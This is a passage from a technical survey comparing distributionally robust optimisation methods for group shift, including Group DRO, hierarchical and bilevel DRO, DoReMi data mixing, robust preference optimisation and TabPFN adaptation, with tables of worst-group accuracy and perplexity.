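Jo, Kim and Chae choose r without using the shifted test data. They arrange each group's examples along a line by how similar their representations are, hold out the fifth at either end, and pick the r with the best accuracy on the held-out minority examples. In Waterbirds, one end contained mostly long-beaked birds and the other mostly short-beaked ones.

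Hierarchical DRO reached 72.1% on the shifted CelebA data, 12 points above Group DRO. Without the shift, it led by only 1.1 points. In the shifted Waterbirds data, the only waterbirds over land in training were ducks and other waterfowl, while the test used seabirds. With corrected labels, this shift lowered Group DRO from 94.1% to 91.7% and hierarchical DRO from 95.1% to 93.7%. Ordinary Wasserstein DRO, which uses one radius for the whole dataset and no group weights, did much worse on both shifted datasets at every radius tested.

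### Learning the settings on validation data

Hierarchical DRO adds a radius to the settings that need tuning. Shen and colleagues learn such settings during training by bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem depends on the solution to another.

The lower-level problem fits the last layer W to the training data for a given encoder θ (all the earlier layers), radii r_g and penalty strength ρ. With m groups and loss L_g^train for group g, perturbed by up to r_g, it is

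min_W max_q { Σ_g q_g L_g^train(W, θ, r_g) − (ρ/2) Σ_g (q_g − 1/m)² + (λ/2)‖W‖² }

The term with ρ keeps the group weights close to equal. If one of four groups has a loss of 1.0 and the others have losses of 0.2, the worst group gets 85% of the weight at ρ = 1 but only 31% at ρ = 10. At ρ = 0 it gets all the weight, as in Group DRO.

The upper-level problem is to choose θ, ρ and the radii so that the resulting network has the lowest worst-group loss on the validation set. Solving the lower-level problem completely after every change would take too long, so Shen and colleagues penalise its duality gap, which is zero only at a solution, and train both levels together.

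The table compares worst-group accuracy on the shifted CelebA data in the two studies, with the spread over three runs in brackets.

| Method | Jo, Kim and Chae | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 59.8 (3.2) | 59.2 (0.1) |
| DFR, refitted on training data | 50.3 (3.5) | 65.5 (4.8) |
| PDE | 56.3 (11.2) | 35.9 (3.4) |
| Hierarchical DRO | 72.1 (2.0) | 72.4 (3.0) |
| Bilevel, no perturbation | – | 77.0 (4.3) |
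| Bilevel, radius from a grid search | – | 82.5 (2.0) |
| Bilevel, learned radius for each group | – | 82.8 (3.1) |

The studies' results are close for Group DRO and hierarchical DRO but differ by 15 points for DFR and 20 for PDE, even though Shen and colleagues built the shifted dataset in the same way. Such large differences between runs of the same baseline are a good reason to distrust small leads when comparing results from separate papers.

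Bilevel training beats Group DRO by 23.6 points, and by 17.8 without perturbation. Learning the radii is barely better than choosing them by grid search. The main benefit must therefore come from another part of the bilevel approach, and extra data is an obvious candidate. Most of the other methods use the validation set only to choose settings, but bilevel training also uses it to train the encoder, which adds 172 group-labelled examples of blond men. Training Group DRO on the combined training and validation sets would test this explanation, but the comparison does not include it.

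The shifted test set contains only 116 blond men. Bilevel training leads hierarchical DRO by 10.4 points, which is about twice the standard error of the difference if errors are independent. The perturbation adds 5.8 points, equivalent to fewer than seven photographs.

A single run of bilevel training was faster than one of hierarchical DRO on CelebA (129 seconds compared with 3,145) but slower on CivilComments (3,912 seconds compared with 625). However, hierarchical DRO needed a search over 16 combinations of settings, which made its total time longer than bilevel training's on CivilComments too.

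A second version of the method needs no group labels for the training set. Like PG-DRO, it learns a soft group predictor, but it adjusts the predictor to lower the worst-group validation loss rather than to identify the attribute correctly. With group labels for 15% of the validation set, it reached 76.7% on the shifted CelebA data, compared with 66.7% for PG-DRO, 58.6% for SSA, 51.4% for XRM, 47.1% for GIC and 25.0% for ERM. These figures depend on very few labelled examples of the worst group. A random 15% would include about 26 blond men, and Shen and colleagues' methods divide these between two uses.

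Another experiment created a shift in CivilComments, where toxic comments that mention Black people also mention White people only at test time. Group DRO reached 34.8% and ERM 36.8%, so using group labels in training gave no measurable benefit here. Bilevel training with a single learned radius reached 59.5%, but its average accuracy was 9 points below Group DRO's.

### With only eight minority images

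The usual benchmarks have many more minority examples than some medical datasets. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested what happens when such examples are very scarce. They cut four image datasets to 800 training and 200 validation images each, with 8 training and 2 validation images in each minority group. Each of these four datasets has a symmetric version with two minority groups and an asymmetric version with one. A fifth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, kept its natural proportions, with 93 training images in the smallest group.

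Every correction method was applied to the same biased network, a ResNet18 trained from random weights by ERM. Group DRO normally trains from scratch, but here it started from this trained network. DFR had to reuse training images because holding some back would have left even fewer for the original network.

The study focuses on methods that use explanations of a network's decisions. RR-ClArC finds the direction in the network's representation that corresponds to the spurious attribute and penalises the network's sensitivity to that direction. CFKD edits each image with a generative model until the network's prediction changes. If a teacher judges that the true class has not changed, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

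The table shows worst-group test accuracy with correct group labels. The spurious feature is background brightness in "Squares", a watermark in "Smiling", the person's sex in "Blond", the hospital's staining colour in "Camelyon17", and the follicle's size in "Follicles".

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
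| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 65.4 | 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
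| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Group DRO improves worst-group accuracy in eight of nine cases and raises the mean over all nine from 22% to 48%. DFR averages 36%, RR-ClArC 61% and CFKD 63%. But on the blond-hair task, Group DRO gains only one to two and a half points, or two and four of the 165 test images in the worst group. It reaches 88.9% with the full CelebA training set, which suggests that it needs far more than eight minority examples, although the smaller network and the lack of pretraining also contribute to the gap.

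On every dataset except Follicles, DFR's balanced subset contained just 32 images, and the ERM network usually classified all of them correctly before the correction began. That left almost no loss to drive changes in the last layer. On Follicles, the network classified only 82% of the balanced subset correctly, and DFR gave the best result.

CFKD's high scores depend on a good teacher. Delzer and Bender's teacher was a network they had trained on data without the spurious correlation, used as a substitute for a human expert. The method made four edited versions of each image, so an expert would have to judge about 4,000 images. Labelling all 1,000 original images by group would take fewer judgements.

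Model selection is unreliable with so little validation data. Delzer and Bender chose models by the average of the four group accuracies, and one image in a minority group changes this average by 12.5 points. In the symmetric version of Smiling, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with the correct group labels and 40.8% with automatically inferred ones. Only 20% of the images in one of the inferred minority groups belonged there, so Group DRO's better result with the inferred labels suggests that chance played a large part.

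### Does DRO improve generalisation at all?

Zhai, lead author of *DORO*, doubts in the 2025 thesis *Contextures* that DRO methods improve generalisation under distribution shift. The theory of generalised reweighting provides a reason for this doubt.

Some of the results above support this view. CVaR gained 0.1 points over ERM on MultiNLI, and Group DRO did no better than ERM on the shifted CivilComments data. PDE also matches Group DRO on the standard image benchmarks, which suggests that group labels may matter more there than the worst-case objective.

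The evidence against Zhai's doubt comes from Group DRO with strong regularisation or early stopping, which prevents the perfect fit that the theory assumes. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 41 points over ERM. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, Group DRO reached 59.2% even with the shift in glasses, compared with 25.0% for ERM. On MultiNLI, Group DRO beat fixed weights based on the same group labels by 12.9 points, so the objective itself can matter too.

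Zhai's doubt therefore seems justified for DRO without group labels, because its gains are small or unreliable on most benchmarks. But the doubt is too broad when applied to Group DRO if the groups are known, each has enough examples, and only their proportions change.

The last table lists the main scores. Methods that use group labels for training also use them for validation. "Shifted" means that blond men wear glasses only at test time. Rows from different sources can differ in their networks and tuning.

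| Method | Group labels needed | Benchmark | Worst-group accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | Validation, for selection | Waterbirds; CelebA | 75.9; 64.4 | Liu and colleagues |
| CVaR-DORO | Validation, for selection | Waterbirds; CelebA | 77.0; 75.6 | Han and colleagues |
| CVaR-DORO | Validation, for selection | CelebA, 16 groups | 72.2 | Zhai and colleagues |
| JTT | Validation, for selection | Waterbirds; CelebA | 86.7; 81.1 | Liu and colleagues |
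| GIC | None for training | Waterbirds; CelebA | 86.3; 89.4 | Jo, Kim and Chae |
| SSA | Validation, for fitting and selection | Waterbirds; CelebA | 89.0; 89.8 | Jo, Kim and Chae |
| ProME | Validation, for fitting and selection | Waterbirds; CelebA; CivilComments | 93.1; 89.3; 78.7 | Wang and colleagues |
| DFR, refitted on training data | Training | Waterbirds; CelebA | 90.2; 80.7 | Jo, Kim and Chae |
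| PDE | Training | Waterbirds; CelebA | 90.3; 91.0 | Jo, Kim and Chae |
| Group DRO | Training | Waterbirds; CelebA | 90.6; 89.3 | Jo, Kim and Chae |
| Hierarchical DRO | Training | Waterbirds; CelebA | 90.8; 90.4 | Jo, Kim and Chae |
| XRM | None for training | CelebA, shifted | 51.4 | Shen and colleagues |
| Group DRO | Training | CelebA, shifted | 59.8 | Jo, Kim and Chae |
| Hierarchical DRO | Training | CelebA, shifted | 72.1 | Jo, Kim and Chae |
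| Bilevel, soft inferred groups | 15% of validation, for fitting and selection | CelebA, shifted | 76.7 | Shen and colleagues |
| Bilevel hierarchical DRO | Training, and validation for fitting | CelebA, shifted | 82.8 | Shen and colleagues |
| Group DRO after ERM | Training | Blond hair, 8 minority images: symmetric; asymmetric | 39.4; 43.0 | Delzer and Bender |

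## Language models and other foundation models

The "large" networks in the DORO experiments were ResNet18, with about 11 million parameters, and BERT-base, with about 110 million. Today's language models often have billions. Developers pretrain these foundation models on broad data, and then they or others adapt them to many tasks. Group proportions can shift at every stage. Pretraining text comes from sources of very different sizes, preference data comes from people who disagree, and the data for a single task may contain rare groups.

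The theory that reweighting converges to the ERM solution applies better to adaptation than to pretraining, because it assumes that the network fits every training example. Pretraining usually passes over most of the text only once or a few times, so the losses stay well above zero. A large model fine-tuned for many epochs on a few thousand examples can memorise them, and then early stopping or strong regularisation matters again.

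### Topic CVaR

A language model's loss is the negative log-probability it assigns to each word. Researchers usually report perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss per word, where lower is better. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) showed that adding text on other subjects can make a model worse. Their model had a perplexity of 32 on new Yelp reviews when trained only on Yelp reviews, but 43 when they added nine news sentences for every review sentence.

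Applying CVaR to single sentences gave much worse results. With α = 0.2, perplexity exceeded 80 for every mixture of reviews and news. Outliers are again the cause, since the worst fifth of the unlabelled text can consist entirely of disfluent sentences.

Oren and colleagues' method, topic CVaR, changes both the uncertainty set and the loss. A clustering program sorts the sentences into ten topics, and the worst case ranges over mixtures of topics. Sentences within a topic keep their relative weights, so a few garbled ones cannot dominate. The objective is

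max_q Σ_z q_z (E[−log p_θ(x) | z] − H_z), with q_z ≤ p_z/α and Σ_z q_z = 1

where p_z is the share of topic z in the training data and H_z is a baseline, the loss that a good model would still have on that topic. Suppose the model has a loss of 4.6 on news, where 4.5 is the best possible, and 3.8 on reviews, where 3.3 is possible. The raw loss puts the weight on news, which has little room for improvement. After subtracting the baseline, the remaining losses are 0.1 and 0.5, so the weight goes to reviews.

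Nobody knows the best possible loss, so Oren and colleagues estimate it with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. The estimate may be too high or too low, as long as the error is about the same for every topic.

When reviews made up one tenth of the training data, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, about half the increase caused by the added news. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from another site, which were not in the training data. Without the baseline, training concentrated almost entirely on news. A poor choice of α raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points. Small values made training unstable, so Oren and colleagues never used an α below 0.2.

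### DoReMi: using Group DRO to choose the data

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, apply a similar idea to pretraining, but they keep only the group weights and discard the robust model. The groups are data sources, such as Wikipedia or GitHub, and the procedure has three stages:

1. Train a small reference model on the original proportions.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with the Group DRO update, using each source's excess loss over the reference model. Average the group weights over all training steps.
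3. Train the large model in the ordinary way on data sampled in these average proportions.

For source i, the excess loss on a batch is

λ_i = (1/N_i) Σ_x Σ_j max{ℓ_θ,j(x) − ℓ_ref,j(x), 0}

where N_i is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) from that source, x runs over its texts and j over the tokens in each text. Random strings have a high loss under both models, so their excess loss is low. A high excess loss means that the reference model has learned something the proxy has not.

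Setting negative per-token differences to zero keeps the loss non-negative, as the Group DRO update requires, but it can overstate the average excess loss. If the proxy's loss is one unit higher than the reference model's on half the tokens and one unit lower on the other half, the average excess is zero, but the formula gives 0.5. Sources on which the difference between the two models' losses varies erratically from token to token can therefore get too much weight.

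Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to set the data proportions for a model with 8 billion. On the Pile, a text collection with 22 sources, the large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points. It matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Finding the proportions took 8% of the computation needed to train the large model. The table gives the logarithm of perplexity.

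| Model | Worst source | Mean of sources | Sources better than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original proportions | 1.71 | 1.64 | – |
| 8B, proportions from a 280M proxy | 1.46 | 1.40 | 22 of 22 |
| 8B, proportions from a 1B proxy | 1.58 | 1.54 | 22 of 22 |
| 1B, original proportions | 1.94 | 1.87 | – |
| 1B, proportions from a 1B proxy | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |
| The 1B proxy itself | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |

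The last row is the most relevant to Group DRO as a training method. The 1B model trained directly with Group DRO did worse than the ordinary 1B model on every source, although the proportions it produced were useful. Xie and colleagues suspect that the cause is the difference between reweighting the loss and resampling the data, but they did not test this.

The proportions DoReMi chose are hard to interpret as protection for small groups. The 280M proxy raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut the share of arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%, while the 1B proxy gave more weight to a different web source. On a second collection, with eight sources, one round of DoReMi gave about the same downstream accuracy as equal proportions. A second round matched the accuracy of proportions that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks. Xie and colleagues warn that with very finely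 divided sources, DRO could put all the weight on a few of the worst examples.

### Attempts to reproduce or replace DoReMi

Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*, trained 1B-parameter models on the Pile. Average perplexity was 0.7% higher with the published DoReMi proportions than with the original proportions. Xie and colleagues, the DoReMi team, then recomputed the proportions for Albalak and colleagues' tokeniser, which splits text differently from the one used for DoReMi. The new proportions lowered perplexity by 2.6%, close to the 4% implied by Xie and colleagues' own 1B results but far below the 21% implied by their 8B results.

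Albalak and colleagues' online alternative adjusts the proportions during a single training run, giving more weight to sources with a high current loss. It reduced perplexity by a further 2.4%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, was 27.5% with the original proportions, 27.9% with the recomputed ones and 28.4% with the online method.

In *DataFlex* (2026), DoReMi improved a 3B Llama model's MMLU score by only 0.45 points, to 25.6%, though it gave the lowest perplexity of the three methods tested. DoReMi's worst-case objective favoured large sources, whereas Albalak and colleagues' method gave more weight to small ones. According to *Aioli* (2024), existing methods for choosing data proportions did worse than simple stratified sampling on at least one of six datasets, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity.

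The main advantages claimed for newer methods are lower computation and greater stability. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes a search that needs about one 87th of DoReMi's computation and reports that DoReMi's weights fluctuate strongly during training. *TANDEM* (2026) uses bilevel optimisation and reports its clearest advantage when data are scarce.

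Researchers have not settled whether high-loss sources should get more weight. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) multiplies each source's loss by a weight proportional to 1/√loss, so a source with four times the loss gets half the weight. In a test with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, the weights from this rule ended up close to those that had worked well in a separate search. *ToReMi* (2025), which reweights text by topic, notes that researchers use high loss to identify both challenging and noisy samples.

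Others apply DRO after pruning, which removes part of a trained model to make it smaller. *DRPruning* (2024) uses DRO to even out the resulting drop in performance across domains. Cao and Li tried a version of their weight update on a 1.3B model pruned from a 7B one, but they measured average accuracy across tasks, which doesn't show how well the model performs on the worst domain.

### Preference training with groups of people

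After pretraining, developers often train a language model on preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), with the margin

m = β [log(π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))]

Here π_θ(y|x) is the model's probability of answer y to prompt x, π_ref is a frozen reference model, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers.

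In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) minimise the highest DPO loss of any group. Each group shares a background, such as a demographic or a company team, and the prompt includes a description of the group. On opinion data from several countries, they report lower loss for the worst group, smaller differences between groups and higher accuracy than without the group objective.

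The group description matters when groups prefer opposite answers. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A, 10% prefer B, and the prompt does not identify the group. Ordinary DPO settles at a margin of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in favour of A, where the loss is 0.11 for the majority and 2.3 for the minority. The worst-group loss is lowest at a margin of zero, where training has favoured neither answer and both groups have a loss of 0.69. If the prompt identifies the group, the model can give each group its preferred answer.

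Ramesh and colleagues' objective does not treat wrong labels separately. A group with many wrong labels will keep a high loss and receive more weight, like a small group with flipped labels in Waterbirds.

*Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) infers the groups instead of using recorded attributes. Versions of Group DRO and JTT that used the inferred groups outperformed standard reinforcement learning from human feedback.

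### Noisy preferences

Several methods use no groups and protect against shifts to distributions near that of the training data. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lets prompts, answers and labels change together, within a Wasserstein distance (WDPO) or Kullback-Leibler divergence (KLDPO). *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) considers changes in the prompts. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the worst case concentrates on pairs with a high DPO loss, and that preference labels can be systematically wrong. These methods can therefore amplify labelling errors, as CVaR does.

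Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), is designed to reduce the influence of poor examples and wrongly ranked pairs. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) leaves prompts and answers fixed and guards only against errors in the preference probabilities, on the grounds that more data will not remove human disagreement.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine three kinds of protection. Their method reweights groups, perturbs the internal representation of each prompt, and assumes that up to a share s of the labels may be flipped. For a positive margin, the worst case of flipping gives

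(1 − s) log(1 + e^(−m)) + s log(1 + e^m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) + s·m

The best margin is now ln((1 − s)/s), about 2.9 when s = 0.05, instead of infinity. This stops the model from becoming ever more confident, but it does not remove suspect pairs. If a label is wrong and the model ranks the two answers correctly, m is negative, the extra term is zero, and the pair keeps its full DPO loss. DORO would drop such a pair if its loss were among the highest.

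In the main experiment, the groups are six clusters of similar prompts and answers from a dataset of emotional texts. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly. Jian and Yang changed the group proportions, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and changed the reward function that generates the preferences. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a 0.5B Qwen model.

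| Method | Group shift | Preference shift | All shifts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.2 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 77.1 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| WDPO | 78.9 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| TPO, group weights only | 76.8 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
| TPO, label protection only | 78.0 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| TPO, prompt perturbation only | 80.4 | 83.0 | 79.7 |
| TPO, all three | 81.7 | 82.3 | 79.9 |

Perturbing the prompts accounts for most of the improvement. Group weights alone add only 0.6 points even when the group proportions change, and with a 1B Llama model they add nothing (83.4% with and without them). Clusters of similar texts may not be the groups on which these models fail.

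Jian and Yang also flipped training labels deliberately. rDPO, which corrects for a known type of label noise, did best when the flips were random. When an attacker flipped the pairs with the clearest preferences, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO did best at high ones. These tests measured overall preference accuracy, so they do not show how noise affects the worst group.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

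In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) define groups by difficulty. For each mathematics problem, they track how often at least one of the model's eight attempts is correct, and they sort the problems into bins by this rate. A problem changes bins as the model improves. One version of the method gives more weight to bins with a high training loss. The other moves attempts to the bins where they are most useful, without raising the total number of attempts.

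Both start from group relative policy optimisation, a standard method that scores each answer against the other answers to the same problem. Reweighting raised the share of mathematics and science benchmark problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts from 50.7% to 55.7% for a 1.7B model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for a 4B model, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for an 8B model. Moving attempts gave similar gains. Panaganti and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which can exaggerate the gains if scores fluctuate.

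Only a smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark measured worst-group accuracy directly. First-attempt accuracy in that group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%, compared with 37.7% for a version of Group DRO with class-based groups.

The main results are closer to a training curriculum than to protection for the worst group, because the extra weight went mostly to problems with success rates between 60% and 90% rather than to the hardest bin. When every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same score, so none is better than average and the main learning signal is zero whatever the weight.

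This also limits the harm from wrong answer keys, because a problem with a wrong key contributes almost nothing to training as long as no attempt matches the key. But if an attempt happens to match it, training reinforces the wrong answer, and a higher group weight strengthens this effect.

### Adapting TabPFN without group labels

The strongest recent evidence for DRO on a foundation model comes from tabular data. TabPFN, a model trained on synthetic tables, takes the labelled rows of a dataset as context and predicts the label of a new row without further training. The probability it assigns to a label is the total attention it gives to context rows with that label.

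Kim, Jo and Chae, who also developed hierarchical DRO, adapt TabPFN in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (October 2026). They train only a small component that rescales the new row's internal vector before the model compares it with the context. This component has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the total, so TabPFN has about 52 million parameters, fewer than BERT-base.

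The main version, GR, works as follows:

1. Compute the frozen model's representation of every training row.
2. Cluster the rows within each class, and treat each cluster as a group.
3. Use part of the training data as context, and train the rescaling component with Group DRO on the rest.

The other version, MS, gives the model different subsets of the data as context and trains for the worst mixture of the resulting predictions. Neither version uses true group labels, even to choose settings.

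In a simulation, the adaptation worked by shifting minority rows' attention towards context rows in the same group. Two minority groups each made up 5% of the training data, and a typical minority row in TabPFN drew only 23% of its attention from context rows in its own group before adaptation, compared with 56% after.

The tests on real data use six binary classification datasets. Each group combines a class with a value of a binary attribute, and the scores are worst-group accuracies averaged over several attributes. GEORGE also clusters representations and applies Group DRO, but it doesn't use a pretrained tabular model. LSR weights examples by their estimated density.

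| Method | Adult | Bank | Default | Shoppers | Taxi | ACS Income, same state | ACS Income, new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 52.6 | 33.9 | 30.7 | 55.4 | 57.6 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| LSR | 54.8 | 41.3 | 38.8 | 60.7 | 63.1 | 69.0 | 65.2 |
| GEORGE | 60.2 | 73.3 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 52.8 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| TabPFN | 49.2 | 43.0 | 31.1 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 66.8 | 64.2 |
| TabPFN, fine-tuned with ERM | 50.8 | 43.0 | 31.7 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 67.5 | 64.3 |
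| TabPFN with GR | 67.9 | 80.1 | 60.4 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| TabPFN with MS | 67.4 | 78.4 | 57.9 | 77.1 | 65.8 | 71.2 | 71.9 |

GR improved on plain TabPFN by an average of 24.6 points over the first five datasets, and on GEORGE by 9.7. The gain over TabPFN comes from the objective, because training the same component with ERM averaged 47.3%, compared with 72.6% for GR. Updating the whole model with Group DRO reached 69.0% and took ten times as long. GR also raised the average by 15 to 22 points for four other tabular models.

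The gains on ACS Income are much smaller, and GR can make results worse. When the training and test data both came from Massachusetts, plain TabPFN already reached 77.0% on the worst group, and GR lowered this to 70.9%.

Some of the large gains may come from balancing the two classes rather than from finding hidden groups. Clustering within each class gives the rarer class its own groups, and Group DRO can then raise their weight. The main comparison doesn't include TabPFN trained with class weights alone, so it doesn't separate the two effects.

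### Trimming at larger scale

There appear to be no tests of DORO-style trimming on large language models. Zhai and colleagues suggested combining trimming with Group DRO and other reweighting methods, but did not test the combination. Recent work on trimming concerns other kinds of model. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) combines trimming with DRO for models that predict the time until an event, such as a patient's death. It covers the Cox loss, which is not a sum of separate losses for each patient, so trimming requires more than sorting the losses.

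Applying DORO to language models would first require choosing whether to trim whole texts or single tokens. DoReMi's batches contain 512 texts of up to 1,024 tokens, so with ε = 0.005, DORO could drop two texts or about 2,600 tokens. Dropping tokens would probably remove many correct names and numbers, because these are hard to predict. Ranking texts by excess loss would often leave garbled text in, since it has a high loss under both models. Oren and colleagues' mixture of reviews and news would be a good first test, because it needs little compute and disfluent sentences made ordinary CVaR fail there.
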